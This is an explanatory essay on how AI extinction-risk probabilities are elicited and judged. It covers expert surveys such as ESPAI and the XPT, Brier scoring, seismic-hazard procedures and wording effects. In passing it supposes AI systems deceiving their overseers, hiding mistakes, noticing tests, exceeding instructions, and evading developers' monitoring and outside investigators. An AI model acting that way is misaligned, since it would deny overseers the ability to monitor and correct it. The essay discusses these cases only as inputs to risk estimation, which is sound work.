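# Separating evidence gathering from probability judgment when eliciting AI risk estimates

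## The two jobs inside an AI risk estimate

An AI risk estimate is a probability that artificial intelligence will cause a particular kind of catastrophe, usually by a particular date. Most estimates come from asking people who work on AI, and their answers vary widely. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, without claiming precision. The head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, in a September 2026 post quoted in Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated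 survey, gave a 2% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050.

These figures are answers to different questions. Irving names no end date, the Anthropic figure covers ten years, and LEAP's catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is well short of extinction. The choice of event alone can change an answer substantially. When LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert's answer was 62% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. "Catastrophic" there meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights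 (University of Queensland, 2026).

Wording does not explain all of the spread. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), participants answered the same question about human extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, while the median superforecaster (a forecaster with a top record in earlier tournaments) gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

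Anyone who estimates AI risk does two jobs. Evidence gathering involves finding out what AI systems can do, how they fail, who deploys them and what defences exist, then working out what each finding implies for the risk. Probability judgment involves deciding how far all of this, including the gaps, should move the estimate, and why it should be, say, 3% rather than 0.3% or 30%. Most people do both in their heads and report only the result.

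*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses a die to show how much a single probability can hide. If you have seen three of the die's six faces, one with a star and two blank, a reasonable probability of rolling a star is 1/3, the share of seen faces that have one. But the evidence confirms a star on only one face of the six, rules it out on two, and leaves three unknown. The figure 1/3 doesn't show how much is unknown. Similarly, an estimate of 25% for AI extinction could come from an expert who is 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety, or from one who is 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of safety and otherwise ignorant, because 0.1% is a quarter of the combined 0.4%. A policymaker would want to know which kind of expert gave the estimate.

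Probability judgments can also change while the evidence stays the same. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described an example in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute asked several hundred members of the public for the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. It then showed them eight or ten improbable events with their known probabilities and asked again. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million, although nobody had learned anything new about AI. A list of tiny probabilities may well lower answers by suggestion, so the second figure is not obviously better. Karger also recalled Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, telling an interviewer that she had to be an optimist about AI extinction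 and then giving a probability of about 15%.

### How to score probability judgment

Forecasting researchers can measure this skill when many questions have known outcomes. They check *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 10% happen about 10% of the time. They also check *discrimination*, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Suppose a second forecaster says 60% on half the days and 0% on the rest, and it rains on 60% of the first group and none of the second. These forecasts are just as well calibrated, and they are far more useful because they help people tell which days are likely to be wet.

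The *Brier score* rewards both properties at once. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. In the long run, the forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.21, and the more discriminating colleague scores 0.12.

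If no AI catastrophe occurs, forecasts of 3% and 0.4%, which are close to the XPT medians, get squared-error scores of 0.03² = 0.0009 and 0.004² = 0.000016. Lower scores are better, so the 0.4% forecast does better by less than a thousandth of a point. On an everyday question, a forecast of 70% does better than one of 60% by 0.07 when the event happens, a margin about eighty times as large. The tiny margin between the catastrophe forecasts is roughly appropriate, because a century without catastrophe is only about 1.03 times as probable if the risk was 0.4% as it is if the risk was 3%. Waiting for the outcome will therefore do very little to settle which forecast was right, unless a catastrophe occurs, in which case the scores would hardly matter.

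### Dividing the jobs, and what that assumes

One response to this disagreement is a *divided procedure*, in which domain experts supply the evidence and arguments, and other people, the *judges*, assign the probabilities. A *domain expert* has deep knowledge of AI or one of the areas it may endanger, whether or not they forecast well. The natural candidates for judges are *generalist forecasters*, who forecast across many subjects and whose reputations are based on how their past forecasts scored. Superforecasters are the best-known of them. The categories overlap, since some AI researchers also forecast well.

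The proposal rests on four premises. Domain experts must know more about the subject than the generalists who act as judges. The generalists must be better at judging probability. The experts must be able to pass on their evidence without losing what matters in it. Finally, the skill generalists have shown on short-run questions must carry over to rare events that may be decades away.

Few would dispute that AI experts know more about AI. Karger says this could matter a great deal because, if the technology is changing fast enough, perhaps only people at its frontier understand where it is going. It is less clear how much of this knowledge bears on catastrophe. Karger found that experts and superforecasters in the XPT differed only modestly about what AI would be able to do, with experts expecting advanced AI by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060. They disagreed more about what would follow.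 The experts gave a 25% chance that annual world economic growth would exceed 15% at some point before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The groups also disagreed about whether regulation would hold dangerous systems back. Training language models does not make an engineer an expert on how governments respond to accidents. If the disagreement is about the consequences of AI, the evidence has to come from a wider set of experts than AI researchers.

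Narayanan and Kapoor raise a harder objection, that nobody has much evidence to give the judge. They read the XPT forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation about what a superintelligent system might do, with no quantitative models behind it. They argue that training in good forecasting habits cannot make up for missing evidence. This seems right about the last step, from very capable AI to extinction. It is weaker for earlier steps, such as how fast capabilities grow or whether current models deceive their overseers, where there are things to measure. Separating evidence gathering from judgment would at least let the judge see which steps have little evidence.

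The case for giving generalists the other half of the work is that they are better at judging probabilities. Superforecasters earned that title by scoring well on geopolitical questions that mostly resolved within about a year. AI researchers mostly have no comparable record. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a survey of 2,778 researchers and is known for its median of 5% for outcomes as bad as human extinction, warns that subject-matter experts often forecast poorly and that its respondents show signs of this.

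Another argument for outside judges concerns motive more than skill. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among others who believe the same. But they suspect a similar bias among forecasters, many of whom have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in existential risk. Karger noticed other selection effects while recruiting for the XPT. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks were not real, and some of the most worried experts may have felt they had better things to do with fifty hours. Having generalists judge the probabilities therefore changes the biases without eliminating them.

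The premise that experts can pass on their evidence fails in at least two ways. Some knowledge is hard to put into words. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people have a limited ability to explain their own intuitive reasoning, and a researcher's sense that a training method is fragile may be an example. Experts also sometimes give conclusions instead of reasons. Karger remembers XPT exchanges in which an expert would base a forecast on the risk figures in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, without resolving the disagreement. In other exchanges, a participant would point out a key fact that another had overlooked, and the other would concede and revise the forecast. These are anecdotes from a very large body of text, but they suggest that specific facts are more persuasive than an expert's authority, and that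 the form in which organisers collect the evidence will matter a good deal.

The claim that forecasting skill carries over to rare and distant events is the most doubtful part of the case. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The record would persuade nobody, because alien landings are too unlike elections, and they think AI extinction is also too unlike anything forecasters have been scored on.

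They add a thought experiment about rare events. Forecasters F and G both know the true probability of everything they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. F and G would need on the order of a trillion forecasts for a 95% chance that F's Brier score beats G's. With the logarithmic score, which punishes confident errors much more heavily, they would need about a hundred million.

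The test needs as many as a trillion questions largely because F and G forecast different events, so luck in which events each one gets outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, something like a hundred thousand would be enough, and only about a thousand of those would concern events with true chances below 1%, the only ones on which F and G differ. A tournament made up entirely of such improbable events could therefore detect G's errors. The organisers would still have to find a thousand of them that resolve soon, and generalising from those events to AI extinction would still be a leap. Karger said in 2024 that there was very little research on how accurate people are at such low probabilities.

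Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. Their argument gives no reason to prefer experts to generalists, because experts have no track record of estimating extinction risk either. If anything, it suggests that superforecasters guess too high rather than too low, because ordinary scoring would not reveal a habit of overstating rare risks. Karger warned that both groups could be wrong in the same direction, so the true risk may lie outside the range of 0.38% to 3%.

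### Other ways to arrange the work

A divided procedure has to beat three simpler arrangements, each of which makes sense if a different premise fails.

- Domain experts do both jobs, as in most surveys of AI researchers. This is the better choice if experts judge probability about as well as anyone else, or if what they know cannot be written down.
- Generalist forecasters do both jobs, working from public sources. Little is lost if the important evidence is already in print, and the experts can get on with their research. AI systems can take the same role: AIRO, an automated dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026, has language models forecast the risks directly.
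- Everyone does both jobs, and the organisers combine the answers, with more weight for people who did well on test questions. No evidence has to change hands, but the weights are only as good as the likeness between the test questions and the real one.

Mixtures are possible too. In the XPT both groups gathered evidence, argued with each other and gave their own probabilities.

A user of the estimates can also avoid choosing between the experts and the superforecasters. Karger advises analyzing a decision with each group's number to see whether the answer changes, as it did in Matt Clancy's study of the returns to science. Lohn suggests that policymakers who ask for a probability also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. A domain expert can answer those two questions without settling on a probability.

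## Assigning the roles: fields that already separate evidence from judgment

Researchers treated knowing a subject and judging its probabilities as separate skills long before the debate about AI risk. In 1968 Robert Winkler, a statistician, and Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, proposed two standards for judging people who give probabilities. Later writers usually speak of *substantive skill*, which is knowledge of the subject, and *normative skill*, which is the ability to give probabilities that match one's beliefs and obey the rules of probability. A geologist can know a fault thoroughly and still give a 90% probability to an event they would bet on only at even odds.

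Heinrich (1971), in *Expert Opinion About Uncertainty*, explained the two standards a little differently, using a weather forecast. Person A gives a 20% chance of rain tomorrow, person B gives 90%, and it rains. B did better by the substantive standard, which on this reading compares the forecast with reality. But if both privately thought the chance was about 20%, A did better by the normative standard, because A reported that belief and B didn't. A single day is little evidence, but over many days the comparison with reality can measure calibration and discrimination.

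Which reading is correct affects what a divided procedure is for. If AI experts only had trouble putting their beliefs into numbers, organisers could train them in statistics, as Heinrich suggests, and would not need separate judges. But someone who sincerely feels 90% sure and is right half the time is reporting their beliefs accurately, having misjudged how confident the evidence should make them. Weighing the evidence is the main task that a divided procedure takes away from domain experts, though their knowledge of the subject may help with it.

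### Pathologists' observations and a formula's predictions

In *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination* (1972), the psychologist Hillel Einhorn tested what happens when experts report their observations but no longer weigh them. He used biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system that was then usually fatal. Three pathologists examined the slides. For each patient, they rated nine tissue features they considered relevant, then the overall severity of the disease. Einhorn knew how long each patient had survived.

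The overall ratings had almost no relationship with survival. Einhorn then used the feature ratings in a regression, a formula of this kind:

predicted survival = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₉x₉

Each x is a pathologist's rating of one feature, and each b is a weight that the statistician chooses to make the predictions fit the known survival times as closely as possible. Einhorn fitted the weights on some of the patients and tested the formula on the others. The formula was only modestly accurate, but it predicted survival better than the pathologists' overall ratings did. The pathologists had seen features in the tissue that were relevant to survival, but lost much of that information when they combined it in their heads.

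This is the most direct evidence that a person can supply good evidence but judge poorly what it implies, and it fits a wider pattern. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed roughly 20 comparisons of clinicians with statistical formulas, and the formulas did at least as well as the clinicians every time.

The study has two limits as a model for AI risk. The pathologists rated severity rather than predicting survival, and they might have done better if Einhorn had asked them how long each patient would live. More importantly, the weights were fitted to patients whose survival times were known, and there are no past cases of AI catastrophe to fit weights to. A generalist forecaster would have to choose the weights by judgment, and Einhorn didn't test whether another person could combine the pathologists' ratings better than the pathologists could.

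### How earthquake assessors divide the work

Earthquake engineers face a problem closer to estimating AI risk. To design a nuclear power plant, they need to know the probability of very strong shaking at the site, including shaking so rare that local records may contain no examples. Specialists disagree about where earthquakes will start, how large they can get and how the ground will carry the waves. In the 1980s, two large studies of the central and eastern United States relied on expert judgment and reached significantly different results.

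The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out how to improve seismic hazard studies. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), the committee attributed the disagreements between studies mainly to procedure rather than to the science, so it set out who should do what. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) keep the same basic roles.

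| Role | Job | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Resource expert | Presents a data set or method, with its gaps and uncertainties | Stays impartial and doesn't say what the data imply for the hazard |
| Proponent | Argues for a particular model and defends it against challenge | Takes no part in weighting the competing models |
| Evaluator and integrator | Questions the other experts, weighs their models and builds the combined one | Must justify every weight and every exclusion in writing |
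| Peer reviewer | Checks the evidence, the reasoning and the procedure throughout | Assesses whether the choices have good reasons, not whether they match the reviewer's own |

In the terms used for AI risk, resource experts and proponents supply the evidence, and the evaluators are the judges. The 1997 report distinguishes evaluating (assessing how credible each hypothesis is) from integrating (building a distribution that represents the whole informed scientific community), though in practice the same people do both. The integrators have to take intellectual ownership of the result and can't just average other people's numbers.

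The guidelines offer four levels of effort. At the lowest level, a small team works mainly from the literature. At the second level, it also contacts outside experts, and at the third it brings them together in workshops. The fourth level uses a panel of separate evaluators, with a facilitator who makes them challenge each other and then combines their assessments.

A Level 3 study, which the NRC treats as equivalent to Level 4 for regulatory purposes, goes roughly like this:

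1. The evaluators gather the existing data and models. At the first workshop they work out which issues matter most to the hazard and what data are available.
2. At the second workshop, proponents of rival models debate them, and the evaluators press them on their assumptions.
3. The evaluators build a logic tree, a diagram in which each branch is a possible model or value and carries a weight. They leave out models they consider indefensible. The NRC specifically warns against giving such models a small weight to appear inclusive.
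4. At the third workshop the evaluators see how their choices affect the calculated hazard, and defend the draft model before the peer reviewers.
5. They revise the model, calculate the final hazard and document their reasons. The reviewers then write a letter saying whether the study followed the procedure and justified its choices.

An example in the 1997 report shows how much the result depends on the weights. Suppose that an event happens on average either once in 100 years or once in 1,000 years, and that an evaluator gives these rates probabilities of 40% and 60%. Over 50 years the chance of at least one event is about 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower one, so the weighted chance is 19%. If advocates did the weighing instead, a proponent who gave the higher rate 90% would get a chance of 36%, and a proponent who gave the lower rate 90% would get 8%, using the same two models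 and the same data. Budnitz and colleagues also advise against reporting only the average when the uncertainty is very large, because an unlikely high rate can dominate it.

This is one reason to keep advocacy separate from evaluation. Science needs advocates who will push a hypothesis and see whether it survives. But a proponent's task is to get a model adopted, while an evaluator has to consider how likely each of several models is to be wrong. The NRC also notes that people favour models they are familiar with, including those they wrote.

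However, the rule lets an evaluator openly act as a proponent for part of a workshop and then return to being impartial. According to the NRC, this has worked well, and some people have pointed out weaknesses in their own models or even recommended against using them. An AI researcher who expects training to produce deceptive systems could likewise present that case, answer questions about it and later help to weigh it against the alternatives. It is unclear whether people with strong public positions on AI could do this as well as seismologists.

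Unlike the judges in the AI proposal, the SSHAC evaluators are themselves specialists. The NRC wants them to have a strong technical background so that they can assess the models and understand how each one affects the hazard. It asks only for some familiarity with quantifying uncertainty, and says project leaders can teach the rest. A generalist forecaster would have the opposite qualifications. Seismic practice therefore supports having specialists who aren't advocates weigh the evidence, but it doesn't support giving that job to generalists.

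The NRC may be too hopeful about the teaching when it says that making experts aware of biases such as overconfidence is the most effective remedy. Psychologists have often found that warnings alone change little. The procedure does have other safeguards, including the live challenges. Early hazard calculations are also shown in relative terms so that evaluators don't become attached to a particular number.

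There is no record of accuracy to show whether the division of roles produces better probabilities. The NRC states that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the right range of interpretations, so confidence has to come from following the procedure and satisfying the reviewers. The guidelines have been practical, and their wide adoption shows that regulators find the division of roles useful. After the Fukushima disaster, US reactor operators used Level 3 studies to reassess their earthquake hazards, and projects in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan have also followed the guidelines. Following them is expensive, and a National Academies panel expected the full version, with its facilitator, to be used almost exclusively for major critical facilities.

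AI risk assessors have their own reason to be careful about the handover. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) distinguish scenario building, which traces the steps from a hazard to a harm, from risk estimation, which estimates how likely the steps are and how severe the outcomes would be. They criticize most existing work for treating the two separately. One result is that people quantify whatever is easy to measure, such as a model's capabilities, even when another step matters more.

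The steps also depend on each other. Suppose a catastrophe requires an AI system to evade its developers' monitoring and then outside investigators, and a judge gives each step a 10% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If whatever defeats the monitoring would almost certainly defeat the investigators too, the chance of both is close to 10%. A domain expert may know which case is closer to the truth without thinking to mention it. Judges therefore need to be able to go back to the experts with questions, as SSHAC evaluators do, though different people can still do the two jobs.

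### Rewarding explanations that improve other people's forecasts

In a SSHAC workshop, proponents succeed when the evaluators adopt their model, and nobody checks whether that made the evaluators more accurate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed a way to check. Tetlock is the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters. In the proposed tournament, forecasters give a probability, read an explanation that another team has written, and give a probability again. The writers' score depends on how much closer the readers got to the truth:

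score = average of [(p − o)² − (p′ − o)²]

Here p is a reader's probability before reading the explanation, p′ is the probability afterwards, and o is the outcome, as in the Brier score. A positive number means the explanation improved the readers' Brier scores.

Suppose an explanation moves a reader from 30% to 50%. If the event happens, the writer gains 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24 points. If it doesn't, the writer loses 0.16. The writer can expect to gain only if the true chance is above 40%, the halfway point between the two forecasts. Writers will therefore lose points in the long run if their explanations persuade readers to move in the wrong direction, or much too far in the right one.

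This could suit domain experts who are poor at judging probabilities. Like the pathologists, they could do badly when asked for an overall number, but they could still earn a high score because their readers weigh the evidence. Karger and colleagues designed the tournament to get teams to explain their forecasts to each other, and left open how to mix generalists with specialists. But the same formula would also work if experts wrote the explanations and generalists read them.

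One practical difficulty is that experts get no credit for a fact every judge already knows, however important it is, and the second expert to mention a new fact gets less credit than the first. Another is that judges may change their minds simply because they have had more time to think. Organisers could deal with this by giving the explanation to a random half of the judges and comparing the two halves.

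The larger problem is that the formula can't be used until the outcome is known. Researchers can test whether an expert's account of AI progress improves forecasts for next year, but they can't yet test whether the same expert's account of extinction improves forecasts for 2100. For distant questions, Karger and colleagues suggest *reciprocal scoring*, in which teams of accurate forecasters try to predict the median forecast of another such team. This gives feedback in days. But an explanation that helps a team predict its peers may not bring anyone closer to the truth, and Karger and colleagues accept that teams could agree because they share a mistake.

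Rewarding people for sharing good arguments may not be enough to change minds either. The XPT offered such rewards, but over four months of discussion neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

### Knowledge that experts cannot write down

One explanation for such failures is that the most valuable part of an expert's knowledge is never written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this *tacit* knowledge, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". If this knowledge is what separates experts from well-read outsiders, a judge working from written evidence will lack what made the experts worth consulting.

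Einhorn's study is a good test of this because reading a biopsy is a classic tacit skill. A textbook can describe an abnormal cell, but pathologists learn to recognise one by looking at thousands of slides. The formula couldn't read slides, but it could use the pathologists' skill because they recorded what they saw as numbers, without having to explain how they saw it. Any further understanding they couldn't put into words could have been reflected in their overall severity rating, but that rating failed to predict survival.

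Other pathologists have taken this kind of recording much further. Pathfinder, a diagnostic program that researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began in 1983, covers more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes. According to *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, the tissue has over 100 features that people can easily recognise, and practising pathologists have used a commercial version of the program. A person examines the tissue, and the program helps work out what the findings imply. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, similarly recommends that designers of such systems capture what experts do well and consider supporting or replacing them where they are weak.

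Some observations can be passed from an observer to a judge more reliably than others. *Inter-observer variation in the histopathological reporting of Hodgkin's disease* (Holman, Matz and colleagues, 1983) compared how nine pathologists reported the features used to classify the disease. The pathologists agreed fairly easily on whether nodules and lacunar cells, a distinctive type of abnormal cell, were present, but had more trouble agreeing on other features. When experts disagree about a feature, a judge who receives only one expert's coding will think it more reliable than it is. Organisers can check for disagreement cheaply by having several experts code the same material.

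AI researchers could do something similar with records of how AI systems behave. They might label each record by whether the system hid a mistake, noticed that it was being tested or went beyond its instructions, without having to explain how they could tell. These labels would capture much of what experience teaches about present systems, but much less of what someone believes about a future system that nobody has observed.

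The seismic procedure gives the objection more support. Its designers chose specialists as evaluators and had them meet the other experts in person, rather than sending written reports to a panel of statisticians. The NRC contrasts this with traditional elicitation, which assumes that experts arrive with the answers and that an interviewer only has to extract them. In a workshop, a challenge can bring out an assumption that the expert had never thought to state, which suggests that some seemingly tacit knowledge is knowledge nobody has asked about. The designers may also have chosen specialists for other reasons, such as satisfying a regulator, and no one has compared specialists with generalists who had the same access to the experts.

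A judge can also use a hunch without understanding it. Heinrich describes a method in which the final decision-maker treats each expert's estimate as data and revises their own opinion accordingly. Suppose an engineer has warned about 60% of the training runs that later failed and 15% of those that succeeded. A warning is then four times as likely before a failure as before a success. A judge who would otherwise put the chance of failure at 20%, or odds of one to four, should multiply those odds by four, which gives a 50% chance. The judge only needs a record of how often such warnings have been right and wrong, but nobody has one for hunches about human extinction.

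## What AI researchers say when asked for probabilities directly

Most surveys of AI researchers are much simpler than a seismic hazard study. An organisation asks each researcher for a probability and reports the median answer. The researchers usually work alone, spend a few minutes on the question and give no reasons.

The best-known example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run since 2016 by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading conferences and one leading journal. It wrote to around 20,000 people, and 2,778 of them (about 15%) took part. The 2022 round covered only two of the conferences and had 738 respondents, 17% of those invited.

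Grace describes the precautions in AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents got $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and the team sent many reminders. The team had also tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered, to learn how they understood them.

No respondent sees every question. Most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, and several topics have more than one wording. Respondents get a wording at random, so the groups should hold about the same views, and a large gap between their answers almost certainly comes from the wording.

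### The risk results

ESPAI asks respondents to assume that unaided machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls *high-level machine intelligence*. Respondents then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, when 352 researchers took part, and again in 2022 and 2023. But the average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents giving 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

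Each respondent also gets one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports these answers for 2023:

| Event | Respondents | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
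| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

AI Impacts treats the similarity of these answers as a sign that the result is robust, but some of them should differ. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet its median was higher, at 10% rather than 5%. Part of that gap comes from people's preference for round numbers, because the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents answer at least 10%. The share who did was 47% for the broader question and 51% for the narrower one, a difference that could be chance. Even so, the narrower question should have drawn lower answers, and it didn't in 2022 either.

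The averages show a similar problem. An "extremely bad" outcome includes extinction, and assuming that very capable machines exist should, if anything, raise its probability. Yet its average was 9%, while *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an average of 16.2% for the first of the direct questions. Respondents may have given the worst outcome a lower probability because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

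Other surveys of researchers asked different questions and got different figures. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports that a 2019 survey of authors at two of the same conferences found a median of 2% for extremely bad outcomes, using a similar but not identical question. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", while 17% were pessimistic. Someone could be optimistic in this sense and still give extinction a 5% chance without contradiction.

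AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024 and reported the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title describes the outlook as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% of respondents said a slower rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said a faster one. Opinion may have shifted since, but the two surveys' questions and respondents differ too much to measure the change.

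### How wording moves the answers

The clearest wording effect in ESPAI comes from whether the question supplies probabilities or dates. AI Impacts gave half of the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach each one. It gave the other half three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and asked for the chance by each date. It then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. In the 2023 survey, the average curve for high-level machine intelligence reached 50% in 17 years among respondents given probabilities and in 34 years among those given dates. Respondents given dates also made later predictions in 2016 and 2022.

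Most questions about AI risk fix a date and ask for a probability. The ESPAI result suggests that asking instead when the risk will reach 5% could give quite a different picture of what the same people believe.

Forecasts differed even more between two descriptions of nearly the same event. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. For *full automation of labour*, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the date was 2116. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, since jobs are made up of tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wrote that the contrast "makes no sense", and considered 2047 late but reasonable.

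*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers no firm explanation, but the questions differed in two other ways. Only the first told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the second, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Picturing one very difficult job may make full automation seem further away than reading the phrase "every task" does.

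The 69-year difference matters for risk estimates. Suppose a respondent in 2023 thinks a catastrophe could happen only once machines can do everything. If that happens in 2047, 76 of the next hundred years remain. If it happens in 2116, only seven remain. The same researcher could give very different risk estimates for the century depending on which description they had in mind. A judge who could question the researcher might notice this, whereas a survey organiser can only average the answers.

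Probability estimates may be even easier to change. In the experiment that Karger described, the public's median for extinction fell to one in 30 million. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, participants saw a list of improbable events, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. The new format may therefore have contributed to the drop along with the list, since few people answering in percentages would think to enter 0.000003%.

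Grace doubts that ESPAI respondents who say 5% mean something far smaller. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, but feels obliged to give a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. Many other respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of them also meant tiny probabilities. She knows of only one experiment that has found such an extreme effect. She also notes that people who have thought a lot about advanced AI, and have presumably come across other small risks, don't give lower figures.

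These replies work well against the idea that people are rounding up, but less well against the possibility that 5% is a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", with no calculation behind it. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random half of its respondents the list and the odds format. A small shift would show that researchers are harder to influence than the public. A large shift would show that neither format reveals a settled belief, though not which one gives the better answer.

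Wording can mislead the people who report a survey as well as those who answer it. LEAP's organisers asked its members to predict what share of the panel would say that the state of AI in 2030 most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario. The average answer was 23%. The first report presented this as the probability of the scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP* after readers, including a writer known as titotal, pointed out the mistake.

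The two quantities can differ widely. One expert might be sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and everyone else will choose slower ones. Another might think there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, but only the first is certain that most of the panel will reject the scenario. Asking about the panel's opinion lets organisers settle a question about a loosely defined scenario, but the answer is easy to misread, and some of the experts may have misread the question too.

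### Whether worried researchers drive the result

Critics of ESPAI have focused on who takes part. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that many AI researchers aren't very worried about AI, may never have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently. Because 85% of the people invited didn't respond, such a difference could greatly affect the results.

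Grace replies that the response rate is normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A more recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, was 53% larger than ESPAI and had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons suggest that AI Impacts made a reasonable effort to get responses, but a typical response rate can still produce a biased sample.

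Grace's evidence about dropouts is stronger. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Grace works out a worst case in which 5% dropped out, another 5% skipped the extinction question, and both groups were the least worried. The true median would then be the current 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

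The worst case leaves out the people who never opened the survey, but a rough calculation can include them. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Respondents were 15% of the people contacted, so that 58% is about 9% of everyone contacted. For the median across everyone contacted to be at least 5%, another 41% would have to give at least a 5% chance, which is about 49% of non-respondents. The median would therefore fall below 5% if the share of non-respondents giving at least a 5% chance were more than about nine percentage points below the 58% for respondents.

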